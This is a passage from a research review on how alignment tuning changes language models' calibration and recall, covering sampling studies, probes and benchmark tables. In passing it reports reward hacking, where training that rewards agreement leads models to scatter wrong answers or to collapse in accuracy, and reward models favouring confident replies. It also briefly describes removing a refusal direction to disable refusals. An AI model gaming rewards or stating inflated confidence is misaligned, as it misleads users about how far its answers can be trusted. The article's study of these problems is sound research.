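| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

After tuning, all six models became more accurate and less well calibrated. Average calibration error rose by 15.8 points. When the team gave the tuned models the same plain prompt as the base models, the rise was still 13.1 points, so the chat format accounts for only a small part of the increase.

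In every family, calibration error grew at least about twice as much in the smaller model as in the larger one. Smaller models make more mistakes, which leaves more room for overconfidence. Gemma 3 4B, which got 42% of the questions wrong, reached the limit of 42 points, the error it would have if it were certain of every answer.

Nearly all the published accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had 285 questions. The standard error of each accuracy would then be about 2.7 points, so the smallest gains could easily be due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of a few points by chance on so small a sample, so the base models may be better calibrated than they look. But chance can't explain the increases of 10 to 36 points in calibration error.

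### Repeated sampling on short-answer questions

A multiple-choice test shows how a model divides its probability among supplied answers. The best evidence for short factual answers comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured semantic confidence in base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran more than 650 tests on four question sets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct (mainly competition problems).

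They took up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 replies for each question at a temperature of 1. On the factual sets, a separate language model extracted a short answer where needed and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". The team then checked whether the most frequent answer was correct.

Every prompt included five worked examples, for both base and tuned models. This makes the comparison fairer than the one on *Chinese SimpleQA*, where only the base models got examples. Some prompts called for a word or phrase and others for a full sentence. On the mathematics sets, the team also tested a prompt that called for written reasoning before the answer.

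Base models that answered directly, including those with fewer than 1 billion parameters, were well calibrated in nearly every test. Their calibration error had no visible relation to their accuracy. The form of the answer also made little difference to calibration, as the theory predicts.

One exception was the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answering GSM8K questions in full sentences. It was poorly calibrated, and a small add-on trained to predict its answers from the question alone did badly. Among the 15 combinations of model and answer style that the team checked this way, calibration was generally good where the add-on could predict the answers and poor where it couldn't.

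Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, Nakkiran and colleagues found no combination of model type and answer style that was mostly underconfident. The 60/40 example predicts this overconfidence.

The gap was extreme for the Qwen3 models on competition mathematics. For those with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the calibration error of direct answers was at most 0.03 before tuning and between 0.49 and 0.95 afterwards. The highest values are somewhat suspect, because an error of 0.95 requires a model to give almost the same answer in every sample and to be wrong on about 95% of the problems. Qwen models also sometimes wrote out their reasoning when asked for a single word. The team therefore excluded long replies, but some extracted answers may still have been fragments of text.

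An overconfident model's calibration error can't be larger than its share of wrong answers. A model that gets 70% of TriviaQA right can be overconfident by at most 30 points, while one that gets 5% of SimpleQA right can be overconfident by up to 95. The same tuning could therefore look far more harmful on hard questions than on easy ones. Apart from this limit, the team found little relation between accuracy and calibration error among overconfident models.

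Very low confidence is also hard to measure with 50 samples. If a model picks a birthday at random from 365 dates, there is a 97% chance that at least two of its 50 answers will match. Its measured confidence would then be 4% or more, although its chance of being right is 0.3%. This bias is small compared with the overconfidence of many tuned models, but it matters for a small base model that scores 5%.

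Reasoning before answering changed the results again, making base models underconfident on GSM8K problems. For example, if a model gave the right answer in 60% of its samples on every problem and spread the rest over many wrong answers, its most frequent answer would always be right, but its confidence would be only 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test reasoning on TriviaQA or SimpleQA, so these findings may not carry over to recent models that reason before answering factual questions.

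### SFT compared with preference tuning

In theory, SFT should preserve calibration, but DPO need not. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three published models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version tuned with SFT, and a version tuned with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

This result supports the prediction, but it comes from only one model lineage, and the DPO model also had more training in total. Nakkiran and colleagues wrote in their 2025 preprint that reinforcement learning breaks calibration, but in the abstract of the version accepted at the ICLR conference in 2026, they attribute the damage to instruction-tuning procedures in general. The Mistral comparison gives no reason to think that SFT is as harmful as DPO.

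*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared the two methods on identical data, starting from an already tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. SFT cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and reinforcement learning made the model's confidence less reliable. Its proposed repair is a round of SFT after reinforcement learning.

That experiment probably makes DPO look worse than it would with ordinary preference data. For TriviaQA questions, each preference pair set the reference answer against an empty reply. Such a pair trains the model to prefer "Canberra" to an empty reply but includes no comparison between "Canberra" and a wrong answer such as "Sydney". The model can learn this preference by becoming more likely to give any answer at all. Preference pairs with plausible wrong answers might affect calibration quite differently.

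### Confidence in words

Many users can't see a model's probabilities and won't ask the same question 50 times, but they can ask the model how sure it is. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that, for models tuned with human feedback, this stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities on TriviaQA and other question sets.

This does not contradict the overconfidence that Wei and colleagues found on SimpleQA, because a model's stated confidence can be closer to its accuracy than its answer probabilities are and still be too high. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and it gives them an average probability of 92% and states an average confidence of 75%. Its stated confidence is then 15 points too high, compared with 32 points for its probabilities.

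SimpleQA also favors questions that GPT-4 models had missed. Even a calibrated model would look overconfident on a set made up largely of its own mistakes, because the filter removes questions on which its confidence was justified. This bias should be weaker for models that were not used to select the questions.

Stated and sampled confidence can also disagree within a single model, as they did for o1-preview on SimpleQA. Its sampled confidence closely matched its accuracy, but this may be partly luck, because Wei and colleagues' string matching lowers the measured share of answers that agree.

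Repeated sampling and stated confidence measure different behaviour. Repeated sampling shows how a model's probability is divided among competing answers, and a reward for correct answers changes this division directly. Stated confidence is generated text, so it depends on how people express certainty in the training data and on which statements of confidence the raters rewarded. Tuning could therefore push most samples towards one answer while the model's stated confidence stayed at 70%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models favoured confident replies whether or not they were correct, a bias that would inflate stated confidence.

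They also compared stated confidence before and after tuning. For each MMLU question, they presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. On average, the calibration error of the stated percentages rose from 39 points in the base models to 61 in the tuned models. These errors can't be compared with those for the model's chosen letters, because three of the four options presented were wrong. A model that said "85%" every time would have an error of 60 points. The test mainly measures how readily a model endorses an answer presented as its own.

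When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented tuned models' own answers as coming from the user, the models' stated confidence fell by 18 points on average, and so did their calibration error. This method needs no retraining, and it cannot reduce accuracy because the model has already answered. It would be useful for checking short answers, provided the model does not simply agree with the user.

### Training for agreement on correct answers

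Other methods repair calibration by changing the model. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) added a reward for semantic confidence to reinforcement learning. A reward for correctness alone gives every wrong answer zero, whether the model gives it once or in every sample. The added reward is higher for correct answers that agree with the other sampled answers and for wrong answers that don't.

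Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question about Australia's capital: three "Canberra", four "Sydney" and one "Melbourne". Each "Canberra" matches two of the other seven answers, so it scores 1 for being correct plus 2/7 for agreement. Each "Sydney" differs from four of the other seven, so it scores 4/7 for disagreement. "Melbourne" differs from all seven, so it scores 1 for disagreement.

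| Answer | Number of replies | Reward for correctness only | With the agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 1 | 1.29 |
| Sydney | 4 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.89 |

The team trained with GRPO, which favours replies with above-average rewards. For a question about Australia's capital, training therefore makes "Canberra" more likely and "Sydney" less likely, but it also raises the probability of "Melbourne", which is just as wrong as "Sydney". If the model can't find the right answer, it learns to spread its errors over several answers so that none looks certain. The method corrects the model's confidence partly by changing its answers.

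Yu and colleagues trained three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts. They then tested them closed-book on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, including these two:

| Model | Further training | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA calibration error | Natural Questions accuracy | Natural Questions calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
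| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 66.8% | 7.7 points | 44.9% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness only | 68.5% | 9.0 points | 45.1% | 16.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness and agreement | 66.7% | 6.7 points | 44.6% | 11.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 50.2% | 18.8 points | 26.8% | 24.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correctness only | 50.7% | 19.3 points | 27.1% | 24.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correctness and agreement | 49.1% | 8.6 points | 26.6% | 8.7 points |
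| Mistral 7B | None | 67.8% | 9.5 points | 41.9% | 15.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | Correctness only | 67.5% | 11.3 points | 42.0% | 16.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | Correctness and agreement | 67.0% | 7.5 points | 42.7% | 9.7 points |

The agreement reward lowered the calibration error in all six comparisons with the starting model, but by only about a point for Llama. Accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.8 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance on 1,000 questions. The drop in accuracy was clearer on HotpotQA, where correctness training raised Llama's accuracy from 18.8% to 30.8% and adding the agreement reward reduced that gain by about a third.

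These errors can't be compared with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, because the two teams calculate confidence differently. Yu and colleagues use a formula that includes all the answers, so a 60/40 split between two answers gives a confidence of 51%. Their starting models had already been alignment-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair restores the calibration of the original base models.

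When the team trained Llama with the agreement reward alone, without the reward for correctness, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples. On a question the model usually gets wrong, it can easily earn the agreement reward by varying its answers, and it gains nothing extra by finding the right one.

A similar problem may affect training that rewards stated confidence alone. *Rewarding Doubt*, a method in Yu and colleagues' comparison, gives a wrong answer stated with no confidence as much credit as a correct answer stated with full confidence. After this training, Mistral's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 41.9% to 19.3%. It declined 27.6% of the questions and got only about 27% of the rest right. Either it could have correctly answered most of the questions it declined, or the training also made its answers worse.

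A model that states the same confidence for every answer can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model states higher confidence on a question it gets right than on one it gets wrong. Random confidence scores would give 50%.

On TriviaQA, the agreement reward raised this figure from 84% to 90% for Llama, from 83% to 91% for Qwen and from 79% to 85% for Mistral. RLCR, which rewards both correct answers and honest stated confidence, gave Mistral a lower calibration error of 6.1 points but separated right answers from wrong ones only 69% of the time. It was also less accurate, at 63.1%, though the team scored it on a single answer per question and the agreement method on 16 samples.

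*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a model to state its uncertainty, using the spread of its sampled answers as the target. On held-out questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, this training cut the calibration error from 42.0% to 7.2%. The trained model can express its uncertainty in a single reply, without repeated sampling. Because the stated uncertainty can only be as accurate as the samples used to train it, a developer would do better to take them from a model whose range of answers has not already been narrowed by reward training.

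## Evidence from inside the models

Suppose a base model correctly names the recipient of a minor engineering award in nearly every sample, but its tuned version names someone else. Researchers cannot tell from the wrong answer alone whether tuning erased the fact or only made it harder to produce. They can look for the fact in the tuned model's internal activity, or try to bring it out with more samples, a different prompt or further training.

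The internal methods use hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token it reads. Later layers use these numbers to choose the next word. Researchers can save a hidden state, compare it with another model's, or replace it while the model is running.

### Comparing base and tuned models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base, SFT and fully tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They first looked for where each model processes a fact. They gave it pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. They saved the hidden states from the true statement, then reran the false one with one hidden state replaced by its saved counterpart. If this moved the model's answer towards "TRUE",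 that position (a given token at a given layer) carried information about the fact. They repeated this for every token and layer to map the important positions.

The team made these maps for seven sets of statements, which covered the locations of cities, comparisons of numbers, translations of Spanish words and facts taken from the SFT data itself. Each set had 11 to 487 pairs. In 27 of the 28 comparisons between a base model and a tuned version, the two models' maps had a correlation of at least 0.967. The exception involved a Mistral SFT model that classified nearly every statement in one set as true, so swapping hidden states could not show where it processed the facts.

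These correlations may overstate how similar the models are. The words before the city's name are the same in both statements, so their hidden states are identical and swapping them has no effect in any model. The team also set effects in the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. In a more informative test, the team moved hidden states between models. The tuned models could nearly always use hidden states from their base models, but the base models often could not use those from the tuned models. Tuning seems to have added new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

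Du and colleagues also used a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates one property from a hidden state. They averaged the hidden states for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones, which gives a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a new statement's hidden state lies along this direction, the more likely the probe is to label the statement true. They built the probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

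A probe built from the Llama base model classified 81% to 99% of statements correctly when applied to the fully tuned model's hidden states. Depending on the test set, it was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than a probe built from the tuned model itself. Adding the base model's direction to the hidden states pushed the tuned model's answers on false statements towards "TRUE" about as strongly as the tuned model's own direction did, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

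Tuning did change the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. Removing the tuned Llama's refusal direction cut its refusals of such requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction from the tuned model left them at 95%.

The team also tested whether the overconfidence of tuned models comes from "entropy neurons", which make a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order, much as temperature does. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons don't explain the change, because they were largely the same before and after tuning and had similar weights. The comparison covered only weights, so it doesn't rule out that tuning changes how strongly the neurons activate.

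All of this evidence comes from very easy statements. Many people know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and judging "seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three" hardly requires a stored fact. Each statement also supplies the answer, as in a multiple-choice test, so a tuned model could judge it correctly by recognising a fact that it can no longer recall. Averaging over hundreds of statements could also hide the loss of a few facts. The experiments show that tuning leaves a model's general mechanism for judging facts mostly intact, but they don't show that each rare fact survived.

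### Right answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on rarer facts. Its roughly 1,700 questions cover who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record.

One way to measure a model's knowledge of a question is to collect many right and wrong answers, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on output probabilities does.

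One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The example lists two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Scoring answers by the probability that Gemma would generate them ranked the right answer higher in three pairs. Scoring them by the probability Gemma gave to "True" when asked whether each answer was true did so in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

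On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Much of Llama's hidden knowledge could therefore be reached by asking it to check an answer, even one it would not have produced unaided.

To test whether a model can encode a fact but fail to produce it even after many attempts, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question. On 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. They then added the true answer to the list of candidates, and the probe ranked it first on 9% of all questions, although the model had never generated it. The figure falls to 7.2% when it includes only cases where no other wording of the right answer had appeared and the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%, which is about one in eight of the questions on which every sampled answer was wrong.

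An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples probably has less than a 0.3% chance of being sampled each time, so repeated sampling can miss facts that a model still stores in some form. But the probe works only if someone supplies the answer. When the team used it to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had been added to the sampled ones.

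The study tested no base models, so it doesn't show that tuning hid these facts. A base model might have just as large a gap between what it can recognise and what it generates.

### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any fact the model gives only under a new prompt must already have been in the model, unless it was a lucky guess. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compare ordinary tuned models with versions trained to reason. One of its tests, MedConceptsQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about what medical codes mean. The codes form a hierarchy. For example, code 57.95, for replacing a urinary catheter, belongs to the group from 57.0 to 57.99.

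When asked for just an answer, DeepSeek-V3 scored 23.7 points lower than DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. With a structured prompt that had both models work down through the chapters and groups of codes before answering, the gap shrank to 7.5 points, almost entirely because V3 improved from 54.1% to 71.7%.

The same approach worked on PopQA, which has no answer options or official hierarchy. When the prompt asked V3 for related people, places and other facts before the answer, its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 56.9%, level with R1 under the same prompt. Simply asking V3 to explain its answer gave 50.5%, so about half of the gain required no instruction on how to search. A closed-book score can therefore greatly understate what a tuned model stores, even when the model never abstains.

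The team also used 100 medical procedure codes to compare hidden states in the base and ordinary tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements that included the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how a model processes questions but leaves its stored facts intact. The codes are a harder test than the locations of cities, but the difference between 0.966 and 0.976 is small. A tuned model can also represent a sentence much as the base model does without being able to complete it.

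Another way to change the prompt is to recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the training data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the article text up to the answer. They counted a fact as stored if the model got most of eight samples right, either when completing the passage or when answering a question placed after it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions correctly, two of which asked for the fact's subject instead of its object.

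In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall roughly a quarter to a third. Gemini 3 Pro stored facts from the least visited fifth of pages almost as often as those from the most visited fifth (94.5% against 99.5%), but it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

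The definitions create some of this gap. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The article text, typically about 100 words, may also help a model guess. Even so, the Gemma results suggest that most of a very small model's failures concern facts it never stored, and tuning cannot have caused those failures.

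### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Writing out thoughts first helps a model recall a simple fact such as a date, which is surprising because there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They drew up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model, both on SimpleQA Verified and on a set of simple questions about entities. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, the share nearly doubled at some sample sizes.

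Some of the benefit came from extra computation. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised the model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6% to 26.2%. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so switching to reasoning mode cannot explain the whole gain. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made results worse.

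The content of the reasoning helped too. The team extracted the related facts the model had written down, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the advantage. A model asked where a band first played, for example, might do better after listing the band's home city and early venues. But the model can invent some of these facts, and replies with invented intermediate facts were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

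More varied samples would also raise the chance that one of 100 answers is right by luck. Calderon and colleagues found evidence against this explanation in reasoning models, which gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned. Reasoning seems to mostly help a model recall facts it has already stored. In these models, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and only 5% to 20% of those that didn't pass the storage test.

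### Training a model to recall more

Reinforcement learning can improve recall even without written reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) took tuned Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained them further by rewarding correct short answers. They removed test questions about facts in the training set, so the models could not learn the test answers during training. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models.

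| Further training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| SFT | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

DPO lowered accuracy in only one of the 12 combinations of model and test, by 0.3 points. This is more direct evidence about DPO and short-answer recall than the biographies in *FLAME*, and it suggests that the algorithm itself does not damage stored facts. It provides little evidence about the effect of training on human preferences for detail or warmth, because the training here aimed at correct answers.

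To find the source of the gains from reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues sampled each starting model 128 times on every test question from Natural Questions. They then looked at the questions on which the model's main answer, formed by picking the most probable token at each step, had been wrong. If the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 samples, the trained model gave it as its main answer about 52% of the time. If it had never appeared, the trained model still did so 6% to 13% of the time. With 256 samples, the starting models could produce most of the facts that became main answers after training.

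Simple sharpening would have made an answer with a 10% share even rarer, so the training must have taught the models something about which candidates to prefer. They may have partly learned what kind of answer the Natural Questions annotators wanted, since many of that dataset's queries are ambiguous and its gains were the largest. But training on one question set also raised accuracy on the others, apart from SimpleQA, so better recall probably accounts for much of the improvement.

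Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test on PopQA. They trained Qwen3-8B only on questions it could not answer, about facts that never appeared in a large sample of web text. They then tested it on other kinds of facts, which appeared often in the sample but which the model had missed in three attempts. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1% after reinforcement learning and to 1.0% after SFT. The 0% is partly a result of selecting questions the model had missed, because it may get a few of them right on a fourth attempt without training. The SFT result suggests this effect was small.

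None of this improved SimpleQA accuracy much. Yang and colleagues suggest that their models rarely answered its questions correctly during training, which left few successes to reward. That cannot be the whole reason. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the easier TriviaQA, where successes were plentiful. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, and the SimpleQA gain was not statistically significant. Most SimpleQA facts may be missing from a model of this size, or stored too weakly for these methods to retrieve.

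Ma and Hewitt also show how much the form of an answer can distort such results. When they required an exact match, the gain on TriviaQA was 27.1 points instead of 9.9, so nearly two thirds of the 27.1 points came from changes in how the model phrased its answers.

### Withholding or loss

There is strong evidence that tuned models store many facts they don't state. Probes detect some of these facts, and new prompts, reasoning and reinforcement learning get the models to state others. A wrong answer from a tuned model is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the fact. But nearly all of these experiments began with tuned models, so they can't show how many of the unstated facts the base model would have stated.

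The best evidence of knowledge loss is still the experiment in which long training on unfamiliar facts made a PaLM 2 model miss many questions it had reliably answered before. Nobody probed that model's hidden states to see whether they still encoded the old answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al.) cites other work suggesting that a fine-tuned model may keep some trace of a fact it can no longer recall.

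I think the evidence suggests that ordinary alignment tuning leaves facts in the model but makes them harder or easier to retrieve, depending on the training. This evidence is much weaker for rare facts than for common ones. Whether a fact is missing or just hard to retrieve matters less to users than to developers. If the model has a 0.1% chance of giving the correct answer, a user who asks once is hardly better off than if the fact were missing, but a developer may be able to restore it without repeating pretraining.

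### A test for one tuned model

A test that separates withholding from loss needs the base model as well as the tuned one. OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters would be suitable, because researchers can also examine the checkpoints in between. The test could run as follows:

1. Ask the base model several thousand short questions about popular and obscure subjects, with worked examples in the prompt and 128 samples per question. Keep the questions it answers correctly at least 90% of the time, and confirm them with a second batch of samples. Set aside some questions it never gets right as a comparison group.
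2. Ask the tuned model both groups of questions in its normal chat format. Record each miss as an abstention, a safety refusal or a wrong answer.
3. Repeat the missed questions with a demand for a best guess, with the base model's worked examples and with different wording, again drawing 128 samples.
4. For facts still missing, let the model write down related facts first, then give it an encyclopaedia passage that stops just before the answer.
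5. Train a linear probe on other facts, and check whether it ranks the right answer above wrong answers that either model has given.

If the tuned model gives the right answer when the prompt demands one, it was withholding the fact. If it gives the right answer only after many samples, or with the help of related facts or a helpful passage, the fact has become harder to reach. If the right answer never appears in 128 samples, its probability under that prompt is probably below 2.3%, compared with at least 90% in the base model. If the probe can't find it either, the fact is lost as far as we can tell from these tests.

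The comparison group shows how often the same steps produce a right answer by luck. Suppose the tuned model misses 100 questions that the base model answered correctly, and steps 3 and 4 recover the right answers to 80 of them. If the same steps also produce right answers to 5% of the comparison questions, about five of the 80 might be guesses. That would leave about 75 facts that the tuned model still stored and, before the probe is applied, at most about 25 that it may have lost.

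No published study seems to have taken a base model and its tuned version through all these steps. Such a study should also include a copy trained for many passes on unfamiliar facts, like the one in the PaLM experiment. If the steps recovered that copy's missing answers, the most convincing case of knowledge loss so far would turn out to be a failure of recall.

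## Comparisons of released models

A released model's score depends on everything its developer did, from the choice of pretraining text to the last round of tuning. To isolate the effect of tuning, we would need to compare two models that differ in little else. Such pairs are rare among released models, but a few pairs come close.

### Two small OpenAI models

In September 2025, in OpenAI's post about their paper, Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. Both are small reasoning models. The shares of correct, wrong and unattempted answers come from OpenAI's own tests for its GPT-5 system card, and the other columns follow by arithmetic:

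| SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy when attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | 29.7 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | 24.1 | −51 |

By accuracy, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-thinking-mini. Out of every hundred questions, it attempted 51 more, and gave two more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones.

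If o4-mini had skipped as many questions as GPT-5-thinking-mini, but at random, its accuracy would have halved to about 12%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22%, which could be because it is good at choosing which questions to skip, or because it knows many more of the answers than o4-mini does and skips some of those too.

They also can't show that the newer model knows less. It would have matched o4-mini's accuracy if it had correctly answered 4% of the questions it skipped. This break-even rate, which can be quickly checked for any such pair, is the gap in accuracy divided by the share of questions the more cautious model declined. Abstention could easily explain the gap if the break-even rate is far below the cautious model's accuracy on the questions it attempted, but if the two are about equal, that model almost certainly knows less, because a model should do worse on the questions it declines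 than on those it attempts.

### Results at SimpleQA's launch

Differences in abstention were just as large when OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. Wei and colleagues tested these models, among others:

| SimpleQA, 2024 | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 9% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 39% |
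| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 39% |

The two o1 models abstained more than the GPT-4o models. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know an answer. That is plausible, since o1-mini gave 27 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than GPT-4o-mini and only 0.5 fewer correct ones. But the o1 models were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be why they abstained more.

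Claude 3 Haiku had lower accuracy than GPT-4o-mini, but it declined three quarters of the questions. It would have matched GPT-4o-mini's accuracy if it had answered 4.6% of those correctly, and it was right on 21% of the questions it attempted, so we can't tell which model contained more factual knowledge.

Claude 3 Opus, by contrast, would have had to answer 37% of its declined questions correctly to match GPT-4o, nearly the 39% it got right among those it attempted. That would mean Opus declined questions almost at random. It is much more likely that Opus recalled fewer of these facts than GPT-4o, even though the writers had chosen questions that were hard for GPT-4 models.

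### Current models

For recent models, the best source of comparable figures is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the professional-knowledge benchmark that Jackson and colleagues built. Artificial Analysis is an independent testing company, and it runs every model itself. It publishes accuracy, a net score (correct minus wrong) and a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all replies that are not fully correct). Any two of these determine the third. With the net score S and the hallucination rate H written as fractions, accuracy is

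C = (S + H)/(1 + H)

Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy is 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. The published figures are whole numbers, so the shares in this table may be off by about a point:

| Model and effort setting | Version and date | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1, late 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
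| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | v1.1, late 2026 | up to 66% | up to 18% | 16% or more | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1, late 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max), estimate | v1, September 2026 | 61% | 20% | 19% | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | v1, early 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
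| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | v1, early 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |

The limits for Opus 5.5 come from its accuracy ranking. It placed outside the top three, and the third-placed entry scored 66%.

On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort had a hallucination rate of 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was 4 points more accurate than Sol. The GPT-6 Astra row depends on the assumption that Sol was as accurate as GPT-5.5, at 57%. The resulting net score of 41 is just below the 44 and 43 that Artificial Analysis lists for Astra at two lower effort settings. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

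Scores from the two versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removing questions that had become too easy, correcting faulty ones and adding new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, but the net score of Fable 5.1 rose three points with no change to the model.

Small models can have the lowest hallucination rates. On the September list, MiniCPM5-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12%. A model with a 1% rate answers no more than about one question in a hundred incorrectly. A model of this size can't have stored the answers to most professional questions, so MiniCPM5-1B must have declined nearly all of them or given only partial answers. If it got 5% right, for example, its net score would be about 4. Microsoft's phi-4 shows a similar but less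 extreme pattern on SimpleQA.

### Why the rankings disagree

In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) but third for net score (correct answers minus wrong ones), behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Per hundred questions, GPT-5.5 gave two more correct answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro but 15 more wrong ones, so its net score was 13 points lower.

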